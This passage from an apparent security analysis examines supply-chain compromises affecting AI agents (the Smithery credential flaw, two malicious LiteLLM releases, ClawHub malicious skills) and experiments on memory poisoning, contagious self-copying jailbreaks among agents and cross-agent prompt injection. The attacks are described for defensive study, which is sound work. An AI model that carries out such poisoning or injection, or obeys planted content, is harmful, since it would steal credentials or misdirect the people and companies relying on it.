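Anthropic didn't mention the fix in its release notes, so a company that uses them to decide which updates are urgent could easily have put this one off. Digital Matters advises companies to install the fixed versions, restrict who can add new plug-in sources and track which repositories their pins refer to.

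AIR's headline figure of "millions of agents affected" counts agents exposed to the flaw, not agents that loaded malicious code. That exposure could grow as plug-ins become interchangeable. In August, GitHub's *Agent Plugins 1.0 in VS Code, Copilot CLI, and the Copilot app* (2026) announced a common format, developed with AWS, Microsoft, OpenAI and others, that lets a publisher build one plug-in for every compatible agent. A malicious release can then reach several vendors' agents without extra work.

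### An ownership check that failed open

The official MCP registry checks that publishers control the packages they list. For container images, which package a program with everything it needs to run, the registry looks for a label in the image that names the publisher's entry. OSV's *CVE-2026-45781* (2026), a record in a public vulnerability database, describes a flaw in this check. When the outside store that held the image returned a "too many requests" error, the registry skipped the check and accepted the entry, so any logged-in publisher could list an image it didn't control.

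OSV rates the flaw's severity as low, at 3.5 out of 10. That seems fair, since the flaw didn't let anyone alter the image or publish under somebody else's name. The maintainers fixed it in version 1.7.9, so companies that run their own copy of the registry should use that version or a later one. The registry already rejected entries for every other type of package if it couldn't complete the check.

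A second flaw matters more to organisations that connect their registries. GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Modelcontextprotocol/Registry package* (2026) reports that different copies of the MCP registry accepted the same login tokens. Someone who controlled one copy could use a victim's token to gain publishing rights in another and release an update under the victim's name. Comparing hashes across registries wouldn't expose the update, because every registry would copy the same malicious file. Agents could detect it by checking for a signature made with the publisher's own key.

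## How far have real compromises spread?

Guards, segments and signature checks cost money, and they are worth it only if shared components actually get compromised and the damage reaches many agents. The fullest public evidence comes from Smithery, LiteLLM and ClawHub. Researchers found a dangerous flaw at Smithery, which hosts tool servers, before any known attacker used it. In 2026, criminals twice put malware into LiteLLM, a software package that connects programs to AI models. ClawHub, a public store of skills, let almost anyone publish, so nobody had to break in.

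### Smithery: one credential for 3,243 apps

Smithery is an MCP registry that also hosts many of the servers it lists. A developer submits a server's code, Smithery builds it and runs it on rented cloud machines, and agents connect over the internet. This saves developers from running their own servers, but it puts thousands of tools, and the keys that pass through them, in one company's cloud account.

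In June 2025, the security firm GitGuardian found a flaw in the way Smithery built submitted servers. The flaw let a developer read files outside their project, and one of those files contained a credential for Smithery's cloud account. The build system needed the credential only to store finished programs, but the credential also let its holder run commands on the machines. The account held 3,243 apps. Most were hosted tool servers, and some were part of Smithery's own infrastructure.

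GitGuardian recorded the traffic of one hosted server and found a client's access key in it. An intruder could have collected keys from the other servers or changed the text that tools returned to agents. GitGuardian estimates that an intruder could have obtained thousands of clients' secrets for hundreds of outside services.

Smithery fixed the flaw quickly. GitGuardian found it on 10 June and reported it on 13 June. Smithery replaced the credential the next day and finished the fix on 15 June. But nobody has said how long the flaw existed before 10 June, so an attacker could have had weeks or months to exploit it, not just the five days between discovery and repair.

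The flaw exposed 3,243 apps, but the number of agents using them is unknown, since one server can have many users or none. No agent is known to have loaded anything malicious, and GitGuardian reports no evidence of exploitation. Its report is fairly weak evidence that nobody exploited the flaw, because GitGuardian found the flaw and is the only source, and customers would have had little to notice if a thief had quietly copied keys. Large-scale misuse, however, would probably have come to light in the four months before GitGuardian published its account.

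A credential that could only store programs would have prevented nearly all of this exposure. Splitting the apps equally across ten cloud accounts would also have helped, because a stolen credential would then have exposed only about 324 of them. Pinning and signatures would not have helped, because agents never load the hosted servers' code.

Shorter-lived keys would have limited what a thief could do later. GitGuardian found that most MCP servers log in to outside services with permanent keys, although the protocol's documentation recommends OAuth, a system that can issue narrower and shorter-lived permissions. But OAuth doesn't fully solve the problem. Earlier in 2025, criminals attacked the software company Salesloft by exploiting the way it stored its customers' OAuth secrets. GitGuardian cites that attack as a case where the same kind of concentration let attackers reach hundreds of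 companies at once, so Smithery may have been lucky in who found its flaw first.

### LiteLLM in March 2026: two malicious releases

LiteLLM is a model gateway that passes programs' requests to OpenAI, Anthropic or dozens of other model providers, so a machine that runs it often holds keys for several of them. Trend Micro's *Your AI Gateway Was a Backdoor* argues that these keys make a gateway especially valuable to thieves. It also finds that TeamPCP, the criminal group behind the March attack, was attacking a series of developers' tools, including one that LiteLLM depended on, rather than targeting AI specifically.

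That tool was Trivy, a program that scans software for security flaws. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, give three reasons why a compromised copy of Trivy could do so much damage at LiteLLM, the company they run. The company hadn't pinned its version of the scanner, it ran every build step in one shared environment, and that environment held permanent credentials for publishing releases. The compromised scanner could therefore read the credentials, and the attackers used them to upload two malicious versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI. Both versions contained malware that collected passwords, cloud credentials and other keys.

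LiteLLM was thus compromised through a shared component before it became a dangerous one itself. The stolen keys also helped the attackers reach more packages. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes this as a cycle in which malware collects publishing credentials from developers' machines and uses them to infect the next package. The same campaign produced malicious releases of telnyx, another Python package.

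Accounts of how long the malicious LiteLLM versions were available range from 40 minutes to more than five hours. The first version appeared at 10:39 UTC on 24 March and the second at 10:52. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) puts the window at about 40 minutes, yet warns everyone who installed the package without pinning a version between 10:39 and 16:00. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack*, an analysis by the company whose engineer discovered the malware, puts it at 46 minutes, and Trend Micro puts it at about three hours.

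Neither short figure can be right. FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026), a transcript of the investigation, records that the engineer downloaded a fresh copy of the malicious second version at 11:58, 79 minutes after the first upload. PyPI's own record matches this, with a first report after 1 hour 19 minutes and a quarantine after 2 hours 32 minutes, at about 13:11. PyPI imposed the quarantine, so its figure is the one to use. LiteLLM and PyPI had finished deleting the files by 16:00, so that limit is a sensible margin for a warning. A company that relied on the 46-minute figure and checked only for installations before 11:25 would have missed any made in the last hour and three quarters before the quarantine.

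Detection depended on luck. At 10:58, a tool server for the engineer's code editor automatically installed LiteLLM because another package needed it. A bug in the malware made it start copies of itself until about 11,000 processes were running and the laptop became unusable. The engineer investigated with Claude Code, which first attributed the problem to a harmless software fault, and identified the malware at 11:40. Trend Micro thinks that without this bug the theft could have continued for days or weeks. At that day's average rate, each extra day would have added about 1.1 million downloads.

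### Downloads, machines and victims

PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions in the 2 hours 32 minutes they were available. LiteLLM normally gets 15–20 million installations a week, or about 1,700 a minute, which would give roughly 260,000 in that period. So a little under half of the installations in that period included the malware. PyPI puts the share at 40–50% and attributes it to users who hadn't pinned a version and so received the latest one.

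This is the best public measurement of the drop from exposure to loading. It also suggests that a compromise of a popular package reaches a large part of its users but not all, even among those who install it that day. Agents that were already running an older version and had no reason to reinstall it were not exposed.

The number of downloads doesn't show how many agents were compromised, however. An automated test system that starts from scratch each time may download the same package dozens of times in an hour, and some of the downloads will have come from people studying the malware. The malware in the first version also ran only if somebody started the gateway's server software, while the malware in the second could run whenever the machine used Python. In the first 46 minutes, FutureSearch counted 14,532 downloads of the first version and 32,464 of the second.

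The count can also be too low, because a company may download a package once and copy it to all its agents. Suppose the refund company had used LiteLLM without pinning its version, and each of its 1,000 agents reinstalled it once a day at a random time. The window covered 10.6% of the day, so about 106 agents would have loaded the malware. If the company had built one copy a day at a random time and given it to every agent, there would have been a 10.6% chance that all 1,000 loaded the malware and an 89.4% chance that none did. The expected number of infected agents is the same, but the second arrangement would appear in PyPI's figures as a single download.

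Many users of LiteLLM had never chosen it themselves but got it as a dependency of another package. FutureSearch found 2,337 packages on PyPI that depend on it directly, and the version rules of 2,054 of them (88%) allowed the malicious versions. The most common rule set a minimum version and no maximum. The share of installations that received the malware was much lower than 88%, probably because many applications keep a lock file, a list of exact versions that overrides these rules. On the engineer's laptop, one project restricted LiteLLM to older versions and stayed clean, while the tool server had no such restriction and brought in the malware.

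The best-documented victim is Mercor, a company that recruits experts to help train AI models. According to *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026), its disclosure on 1 April was the first official one from a victim of the campaign. The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack* cites a company statement that Mercor was one of thousands of firms affected. Mercor was poorly placed to count the others, and it had an obvious interest in not appearing unusually careless.

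Even in this case, part of the attack path is unknown. The extortion group Lapsus$ published a sample of what it said was Mercor's data, but SC Media's *AI startup Mercor confirms security incident linked to LiteLLM supply chain attack* notes that nobody had explained how Lapsus$ obtained it or how that related to TeamPCP's attack. Hartman's log also mentions a release of data from AstraZeneca and an investigation at Databricks. The campaign went through several packages, so neither can be counted toward LiteLLM's total without more evidence.

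In August, the security firm CloudSEK reported much larger numbers, listing over 2,500 organisations and 434,000 software pipelines. SecurityWeek reports that CloudSEK calls these figures "reconstructed exposure" and warns against reading them as proof that attackers compromised every organisation listed. Like the 260,000 installations, they measure what the malware could have reached.

In March, pinned versions protected customers who ran LiteLLM's official Docker container image. PyPI also recommends a cooldown, a setting that makes installers ignore any release younger than, say, three days. Anybody with this setting would have avoided the malicious versions, which were available for about two and a half hours.

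A cooldown works less well if everyone uses it. The March malware was discovered because it crashed the laptop of someone who had installed it within minutes of its upload. If all users had waited three days, discovery would have depended on the researchers who scan new uploads, and they hadn't reported this one in the first 79 minutes. They might well have found it within three days, but we can't tell from one incident. A cooldown also delays urgent security fixes unless the company exempts them.

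### LiteLLM in October 2026: a signed malicious release

After the March attack, LiteLLM separated the steps of its build process and adopted PyPI's Trusted Publishers, which replaces permanent publishing credentials with short-lived ones tied to a project's release system. FutureSearch had argued that this would have prevented the attack. On 21 October, attackers took over LiteLLM's release system and used it to publish another malicious version.

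*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to May, when an employee accidentally published a file containing the master key to an internal platform for running coding agents. Staff quickly removed the file and marked the key for revocation, but nobody revoked it. On 10 October, 136 days after the leak, an attacker used the key to enter the platform.

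The agents on that platform only needed to propose code changes, but LiteLLM had given the platform a token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's whole GitHub organisation, so the attacker gained control of every repository. As at Smithery, the fault was a credential with far more power than its job required. The attacker then collected tokens from two engineers.

LiteLLM did have two-person approval, but this provides little protection if one account can cancel it. A release normally needed the consent of a special account tied to a physical device in the office, but staff had relaxed this rule that week to publish fixes faster, so any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker had two engineers' tokens, and when a change to the release repository couldn't get approval, the owner's token let the attacker switch off the restrictions. Jensen and Wang acknowledge that the owner's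 account could also have removed the device rule.

The malicious version went out at about 11:40 UTC. Staff noticed shortly before 13:00, and by 13:23 the version was frozen on PyPI. The Docker images stayed up until 14:20 because LiteLLM had to wake the people with access to that store. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that Wiz, a cloud security company, counted about 49,000 downloads. The download rate was lower than in March, perhaps because more users had pinned their versions or fewer were installing the package that morning.

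Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. Wiz linked this to a type of fraud in which criminals run AI models on stolen accounts and leave the owners with the bill. By 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

Checking the publisher's signature wouldn't have stopped this release, because LiteLLM's own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malware, according to *17 posts tagged with "incident-report"*, the company's page of incident reports. The official Docker images, which had been safe in March, carried it too. Pinning an earlier version still worked because the earlier versions were clean. Customers on LiteLLM's private enterprise release were also unaffected. This is some evidence that separate distribution helps, but one case can't show whether the separation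 would have held if the attacker had tried to cross it.

### ClawHub: malicious skills in an open store

ClawHub is the public skill store for OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that people run on their own computers. In early 2026, Koi Security audited 2,857 skills there and found that 341 of them, or 12%, were malicious. It attributed 335 of these to one campaign, ClawHavoc. Antiy, a Chinese security company, later counted at least 1,184 malicious skills from twelve publisher accounts.

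The attackers opened ClawHub accounts and uploaded their own skills. The rules allowed this, and a publisher needed little more than a GitHub account at least a week old. Many of the skills were disguised as useful tools and included instructions to install an extra program, which stole passwords. Because the attackers didn't alter anyone else's skill or take control of the store, ClawHub itself was never compromised by the definition used for the other cases, but every agent that searched it was still exposed to the malicious skills.

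The attack became public within days of the campaign's start in late January, but even that was longer than either LiteLLM release stayed up. Its reach is much harder to state, because 341 and 1,184 are counts of skills, not of the agents that loaded them or the people who lost passwords. All the store's users were exposed, since any of them could have chosen a malicious skill. The two counts also don't show that the problem more than tripled, because the store was growing and they cover different periods.

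The twelve accounts had uploaded an average of almost 100 malicious skills each, so limiting how much a new account could publish, or having a person review its first few skills, would have made the campaign much slower. A limit would make more work for attackers but wouldn't stop them, because they can open more accounts. Neither signatures nor separate copies of the store that accepted the same uploads would have helped. A company that let its agents load skills only from publishers it had chosen would have avoided almost all of the risk.

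### How concentrated downloads change reach

A malicious skill does harm only if someone installs it, so its reach depends heavily on how downloads are distributed among skills. A September 2026 study found that the top 10% of skills accounted for 46.93% of downloads.

In a store with 10,000 skills and a million downloads that follow this pattern, the 1,000 most popular skills average 469 downloads each, and the other 9,000 average 59. An attacker who takes over an average skill in the top group therefore reaches about eight times as many downloads as one who takes over an average skill outside it. Taking over one of the very top skills would reach even more.

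Concentration mainly makes the worst cases worse, as it did with LiteLLM. The average reach of a skill picked at random in this store is 100 downloads however users distribute them, but attackers who can choose which publishers' passwords to steal will try the popular ones first.

New malicious skills start without any users, which limited the attackers at ClawHub. Their 341 skills made up 12% of the store, but would have received only about 7% of its downloads if they had been as popular as the average skill outside the top 10%. Publishers can gain users by advertising, as AIR did with the harmless test skill that it says reached roughly 26,000 agents.

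Concentrated downloads can help defenders too. A store with few reviewers could examine every update to the top 10% of skills and cover nearly half of all downloads. Covering the rest would take nine times as many reviews, assuming each skill is updated equally often. Popular components also have more users who might notice something wrong. PyPI received 13 reports about LiteLLM, the first after 1 hour 19 minutes, while the first report about telnyx came after 1 hour 45 minutes. Two packages are too few to establish a pattern, though popularity probably helps.

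Counting downloads of individual skills can also miss a package that many skills install. More than 2,000 packages depended on LiteLLM, but a list of the most popular agent tools might not have included it.

### Potential reach and documented harm

| Case | Exposed | Loaded | Documented harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smithery, June 2025 | 3,243 hosted apps | None known, apart from GitGuardian's test | None found |
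| LiteLLM, March 2026 | About 260,000 installations, at the usual rate | Over 119,000 downloads | A breach at Mercor, with part of the cause unclear |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | No estimate | About 49,000 downloads | Attempts to use stolen cloud credentials, but no named victim by 26 October |
| ClawHub, early 2026 | All users of the store | Unknown | No reliable count |

The last column gives some support to the view that the danger is exaggerated. The two attacks on LiteLLM produced three malicious releases with a combined 168,000 downloads but only one prominent confirmed breach, and the flaw that exposed 3,243 apps led to none. Part of this gap reflects harm that never occurred, because many downloads were repeats, many infected machines held nothing valuable, and owners who changed their keys promptly made the stolen ones useless. Thieves also have limited time to sort through what they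 collect, although automated testing of stolen credentials, as in October, lets them get through more of it.

But one confirmed breach is a minimum, and the true number is probably much higher. Companies often have reasons to keep a breach quiet, and those that investigate may be unable to tell which of several leaks gave an intruder the key. Harm can also come long after the theft. As far as anyone knows, LiteLLM's master key went unused for more than four months, and for most of that time the company would have seemed unharmed. Customers who never replaced the keys they lost in March or October could still be in the same position.

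Dividing the last column by the first doesn't give a rate of harm either, because the columns count apps, installations, downloads and companies, and none counts agents. The cases are famous because they were large and somebody discovered them. A small compromise, or one whose malware had no bug, is less likely to appear in the record, so these incidents can't show how often a shared component gets compromised in a typical year.

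These cases do show that one compromise can reach thousands of unrelated users within hours. It happened to LiteLLM twice in seven months, the second time after the company had strengthened its defences. This is a practical danger for companies that load unpinned packages from public stores.

Real incidents provide much less evidence about the more elaborate attacks on a fleet. The LiteLLM attackers and the ClawHavoc campaign stole credentials, which is a common attack on software of any kind and doesn't require an agent to make a bad decision. None of these cases involved a poisoned model, an altered refund limit or a thousand agents following an intruder's instructions. Smithery came closest, since an intruder there could have changed what tools sent to agents, but nobody is known to have tried.

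## Do isolated agents do better in experiments?

An experiment can give isolated agents and sharing agents the same work and the same attack, a comparison that incidents such as the LiteLLM attacks can't provide. Most experiments so far concern shared memory, and they support isolation less than its advocates might expect. In the most direct comparison, private memory made little difference to security. In another study, false information spread widely among agents with private memories because they talked to each other. Nobody seems to have published a similar comparison for registries, model repositories or rule bases.

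### What a fair comparison needs

The refund company could organise its work in three ways. A single agent could read customer records, decide on refunds, pay them and email the customers. Four specialised agents could divide that work, each keeping its own notes. Or the four agents could all read and write one shared store.

A single agent holds every tool and credential, so an intruder who takes it over gets the records, the payments and the mailbox at once, even though the compromise has no other agent to spread to. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* makes this point about early tool-using agents, where the failure of one component compromised the whole workflow. An intruder who took over a separate email agent would get only the mailbox, unless that agent could get the payment agent to act.

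Counting compromised agents hides this difference. One compromised agent is 100% of a single-agent system and 25% of a four-agent system, but the company could lose just as much money in both cases if the one in four is the payment agent. A fair test gives each design the same tasks, model, total permissions and attacker, and then counts the money moved or records leaked. It also measures how much legitimate work gets done, because otherwise an agent could get a perfect security score by refusing every request.

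Dividing tools among agents doesn't have to make them worse at their tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) tests this on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in office work, Slack, banking and travel. Splitting each set of tools among specialised agents had little effect on how many of these tasks they completed. Protecting each agent with CaMeL, a defence that stops untrusted data from steering an agent's plan, reduced that number considerably more.

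### One agent, private memory and shared memory

*Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing all three designs. The researchers gave harmful and legitimate requests to a single agent and to teams of four specialists, mainly using GPT-4o. In some teams a coordinator gave the agents instructions, and in others the agents talked directly to each other. Agents with private memory saw only their own history, while those with shared memory saw every agent's actions, observations and reasoning.

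| Design | Browser: harmful requests completed | Browser: legitimate tasks completed | Coding: harmful requests completed | Coding: legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 10.0% | 92.9% | 9.4% | 58.0% |
| Coordinator, private memory | 31.0% | 97.6% | 17.5% | 48.0% |
| Coordinator, shared memory | 33.0% | 95.2% | 23.8% | 38.0% |
| Direct contact, private memory | 7.0% | 81.0% | 20.6% | 54.0% |
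| Direct contact, shared memory | 8.0% | 97.6% | 15.0% | 62.0% |

The single agent was better at refusing harmful requests than most of the teams. Hagag and colleagues think this is because a single agent sees the whole request, whereas a coordinator's specialists see only fragments such as "click this button". In the browser teams with direct contact, each agent knew the overall goal, and those teams refused about as well as the single agent.

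Private memory had no consistent advantage over shared memory. In the coding tests, sharing raised the number of harmful requests completed from 28 to 38 out of 160 in teams with a coordinator, but lowered it from 33 to 24 in teams whose agents were in direct contact. Each difference is less than one and a half standard errors, so both could easily be chance. Sharing did seem to help browser agents in direct contact do legitimate work, as they completed 41 of 42 legitimate tasks with shared memory and 34 with private memory. A third set of tests, on desktop software, is of little use for judging the trade-off between preventing harm and completing legitimate work, because none of the teams completed any legitimate tasks.

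The choice of model mattered more. GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% of the harmful browser requests in any design and none of the harmful coding requests. In the designs with a coordinator, sharing memory lowered GPT-5.4's completion rate on the browser requests from 3% to 1% but raised Llama 70B's from 35% to 45%.

These results can't settle the argument about shared components, because the only attacker was a malicious user who asked for something harmful. Hagag and colleagues did not test poisoned memory or a compromised agent. The single agent's 10% therefore measures how often it agreed to do harm, not how much an intruder could do with its credentials.

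### Private memories and talkative agents

Men, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *A Troublemaker with Contagious Jailbreak Makes Chaos in Honest Towns*, studied false information among agents with private memories. The agents, all running on Llama 3 8B, chatted in pairs for 150 rounds, asking each other questions about a fictional town and storing the answers. One agent tried to convince the rest of false claims, such as the wrong name for the food truck famous for its tacos.

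The table shows the highest share of test questions on which agents gave the attacker's answer, averaged over towns where few, half or nearly all of the agents started with the right information. The self-copying attack used text that got each agent to repeat it.

| Agents in the town | No attacker | Ordinary attack | Self-copying attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 14.7% | 97.3% | 100% |
| 20 | 16.8% | 69.5% | 90.5% |
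| 100 | 13.2% | 32.3% | 85.2% |

Even without an attacker, agents sometimes guessed the wrong answer that the attacker would have promoted. In the town of 100, the ordinary attack raised the rate of that answer only about 19 percentage points above this baseline. The false claim faded because agents reworded it as they passed it on, and after about three retellings their memory searches no longer prioritised it. The self-copying version kept its wording and raised the rate by 72 points.

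So private memory protected a large town fairly well against an ordinary attack but poorly against a self-copying one. Restricting which agents could talk to each other helped more. In towns of 20, the self-copying attack reached 90.5% when any two agents could talk, 44.2% when they formed a line and 38.9% when they formed a star, with several lines meeting at one central agent.

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, cites this study for the claim that shared memory spreads poison more readily. The study can't support that claim, because Men and colleagues define both shared and independent memory but test only independent memory. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) more accurately describes the study as a case of spread through dialogue.

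*Agent Smith* (2024), an earlier simulation, spread a malicious image through pairwise chats between agents. The time needed to reach almost all of them grew with the logarithm of their number, so a million agents would take only about twice as long as 1,000.

Separation can work when it blocks the route the attack uses. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) tested two robots, Alice and Bob. By default, one call to a language model chose both robots' actions, so malicious text in Alice's observations could affect Bob, and it did in three of five runs (60%). Giving each robot a separate call stopped this spread, even though the robots still shared a planner and a memory. Separate calls didn't protect a robot whose own observations contained the attack. Each condition had only five runs, and an earlier test of the shared-call condition gave 100% instead of 60%.

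### Memory contagion

Memory can also spread bad habits. In *Memory Contagion*, Liu (2026) had a source agent write four answers to each question and stored the one that a biased evaluator scored highest. One version of the evaluator preferred long answers. A second agent then answered other questions using the stored answers. Liu compared its behaviour with that of the same agent with a clean store.

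The second agent picked up the preference for length when it ran on DeepSeek V4-Chat. The distance between its behaviour with the biased store and with the clean one was 13.18 (95% confidence interval 9.05 to 21.10). The distance was zero on the newer DeepSeek V4-Pro and on Claude Sonnet 4.6, although Liu ran the Claude test only once. A preference for answers that cite authorities didn't spread in any of 15 controlled runs.

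Liu's abstract reports "no observed safe threshold", and Ding and colleagues restate this as a finding that no level of contamination is safe. But the lowest level Liu tested was 20%, where the distance was 1.2, compared with 9.7 when every stored answer was biased. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a store with one bad note in 1,000 would be harmful.

The size of the effect is hard to interpret too. Liu defines evaluator scores as running from 0 to 1, so two sets of scores can't be 13.18 apart. The biased answers in the store averaged 298 words, only eight more than the clean ones. The paper also reports three different distances, 6.8, 9.7 and 13.2, for what appears to be the same fully biased store. The study had no group of agents with private memories, so it shows that a biased store can influence a reader but doesn't compare sharing with isolation.

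Using newer models, as Liu suggests, may prevent long-windedness, but other kinds of contamination affect a wide range of models. In *MemPoison* (2026), ten models answered 91–97% of questions correctly with clean memory, but poisoned memory shifted 55–67% of their responses to what the attacker wanted. Entries from other agents or tools did more damage than entries from users. This is some evidence against letting agents write freely to each other's memory.

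*Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* found that all 20 models it tested were susceptible to contamination, at rates from 20% to 100%, and that larger models were not reliably safer. Models tended to correct a planted fact if it contradicted something they had learned in training. That wouldn't help the refund company much, because no model learned the company's $500 limit in training.

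### Access rules instead of separate stores

A shared store that limits what each agent reads might give a company the benefits of isolation without separate stores. Lin and colleagues describe an experiment called MemLeak, in which a shared store returned one simulated user's notes to another. The experimenters could prevent this by dividing the store, filtering searches by owner, or checking each result's owner before the agent saw it. Each measure was enough on its own, so a working filter can protect private notes as well as a separate store can.

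In *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026) tested whether filters work in MemClaw, a commercial memory service that some of them helped to build. They set up 24 agents in four groups of six. One agent in each group stored two secrets, one for its group and one for itself, and then all 24 agents searched for all eight secrets.

In the first test, the rules permitted 28 of the 192 searches and forbade 164. The service returned the secret in 72 of the forbidden searches (44%) and failed to return it in four of the permitted ones. A second test gave a much better result. Agents shared 40 facts within one group. Other members of the group found them in 117 of 120 attempts, and outsiders found none in 80 attempts.

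At least 52 of the 72 leaks must have crossed from one group to another. Up to 20 may have stayed inside a group, because the rules also forbade agents from reading a colleague's private secret, and 20 of the forbidden searches tried to do this. Margalit and colleagues attribute the leaks to a search function that only partly respected the group filter, but this doesn't explain why the second test had none.

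They also found that an agent could fetch another group's note directly if it had the note's ID number. The service received the requesting agent's identity but did not use it. The developers fixed the flaw the next day, and agents without permission then got none of the 36 notes they requested from other groups. The paper does not report that the search test was repeated after the fix.

New notes became searchable about a second after an agent stored them, so a poisoned note would be available almost at once. The service did keep good records of where notes came from, correctly tracing all 50 test chains, each four notes long, back to their authors.

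Corrections were less reliable. The service marked the older of two contradictory notes as outdated in all 90 cases where it accepted both. But a filter meant to catch duplicates rejected 206 of the 400 notes in this test before the service could compare them. Many were exact duplicates, partly because the test reused similar wording. Still, "the limit is $500" looks much like "the limit is $5,000", so such a filter could reject a note that corrects a mistake.

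Access rules gave this service some of the benefits of isolation, but not reliably. Margalit and colleagues didn't run the same agents with separate stores or measure how well the agents did their work, so we can't tell from their results which design is better overall.

Access rules also don't check whether a note is true. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies contamination between users of a shared agent when nobody intends any harm. One remedy is to check notes before storing them. In *ConsistencyGate* (2026), when an agent stored everything, half the facts in its memory were wrong and its answers scored 0.45 out of 1. With a consistency check on each new entry, the share of wrong facts fell below 3% and the score rose to 0.88. This was an artificial test in which the researchers knew which facts were true, but the check improved both the memory and the answers,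 so security and performance don't always conflict.

### How far the results apply to registries

Agents write to memory constantly but mostly only read registries, model repositories and rule bases, so poison gets into them differently. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that attacks succeeded 67% of the time against HERMES and 34% against OpenClaw, which stores notes less readily. If the refund company's 1,000 agents share a memory, a customer may be able to poison it through any of them. A registry that only a few administrators can change doesn't have this weakness, so results about contamination that builds up during ordinary work shouldn't carry over to it.

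A poisoned registry entry, though, may be more effective than memory experiments suggest. Agents usually retrieve several notes from memory at once, so they can weigh bad notes against good ones. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026), an attacker's success at getting false records into GPT-4o-mini's memory fell to 25% when the memory already held correct, relevant ones. In one set of the paper's tests, almost every planted record entered the memory, yet hardly any attacks succeeded when the agent retrieved only three records at a time. The refund tool has a single entry in the company's registry, so the agents would have no correct version to compare with a poisoned one.

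*Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) provides the best evidence on what registries serve. It planted malicious content in an agent's current session, its memory or its reusable skills, then activated the content during a later request. Skills were the most vulnerable. This makes sense because an agent expects to follow the instructions in a skill but only to consider a note.

Some dangers are specific to memory. *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) shows that summarising a hostile conversation can produce a note that passes a toxicity filter but still makes later agents hostile. Registries normally deliver exact copies instead of summaries, so an agent that has pinned an item's hash would detect any change to it.

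The results on access rules apply only partly to registries. MemClaw's rules were meant to keep agents from reading other agents' notes, but every refund agent is allowed to read the refund tool's entry, so a poisoned entry would pass the access check 1,000 times. The results do show that a rule can work on one route to the data and fail on another, so a company should test every route.

The finding that private stores don't contain a persuasive message does carry over, because agents in separate segments may still exchange messages.

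Memory experiments are least informative about rule bases and model repositories. An altered refund limit in a rule base takes effect whether or not it is persuasive to a model. A poisoned model from a repository changes how an agent responds to everything it reads, including warnings, and none of these experiments altered a model's weights.

### The missing experiment

A direct test would serve the same poisoned registry entry to two fleets of agents. One could have 20 agents sharing a registry, and the other could have four groups of five, each with its own registry. A single agent with all the tools would do the same work for comparison. AgentDojo's banking tasks would be a reasonable choice, since *Can CaMeLs Talk?* has already divided the tools among several agents.

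If the experimenters poisoned one registry in each fleet, 20 agents would be exposed in the shared fleet and five in the segmented one. That difference comes from the set-up and isn't a finding. If 60% of the agents that load the poisoned entry went on to cause harm, there would be 12 harmful agents in the shared fleet and three in the segmented one. If the segmented fleet had seven instead, the four extra cases would show how much harm had crossed the boundaries through messages.

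All ten agents in the CARI experiment used the same malicious service, so it had no isolated agents to compare them with. *MemoryDojo* (2026) measures how far one poisoned observation reaches into an agent's later tasks, how far it reaches once the agent has retrieved it, and how well the agent does its work. The registry experiment could similarly record how many agents loaded the entry, how many then did harm, and how many legitimate tasks each fleet completed.

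Each fleet should also run without an attack and receive an urgent, legitimate update, because the drawback of segmentation may appear only when the same repair must be made in four registries. Another version could place the poisoned entry upstream of all four registries, where segmentation might not help. A shared registry with pinned hashes would test the third position under the same conditions.

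The experiment would need many runs. Agents in one fleet influence each other, so 20 agents in a single run don't count as 20 independent results. Distinguishing a 60% chance of a serious loss from a 40% chance would take about 95 runs of each design, at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power.

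## Do separate copies fail separately?

Dividing a fleet protects it only if the segments fail for different reasons. The estimate of about 10⁻¹⁷ for the chance of losing all ten of the refund company's segments in one year assumed that compromising one store never makes compromising another more likely. That is rarely true when the same company sets up, updates and administers all ten stores.

### What ten segments can share

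Suppose the company runs ten registries on ten machines. All of them copy new tools every hour from one public registry, so a malicious release there reaches every segment within an hour. The ten model repositories hold copies of the same base model, so any backdoor from its training is in all ten. One build system packages the agents' software for all the segments. One administrator may keep all ten logins on a single laptop. The stores also run the same self-updating program, so a malicious update from its maker could take over all ten on the same night.

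LiteLLM's Docker images, for example, escaped the malware in March but carried it in October, when the attackers controlled the release system itself.

In their reliability engineering lecture slides, *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, Rausand and Lundteigen divide a shared cause into a root cause and a coupling factor. The root cause is whatever goes wrong, such as a thief publishing a bad release. The coupling factor is the property that exposes several items to it, such as all ten segments accepting that publisher's releases. Their examples of coupling factors include the same software, staff, procedures and location. The company can make segments more separate only by removing coupling factors. Better vetting of releases removes root causes, which would help a single store just as much.

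### The beta-factor model

Engineers have a simple way to include shared causes in the arithmetic. K. N. Fleming introduced the beta-factor model in 1975, and Rausand and Lundteigen call it perhaps the most common approach across industries. It assumes that a share β of each copy's failure probability comes from a cause that hits every copy at once, and that the rest is independent. If each store has a yearly chance *p* of being compromised, then

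*p* = (1 − β)*p* + β*p*

and the chance of losing all *n* stores in a year is approximately

β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)ⁿ.

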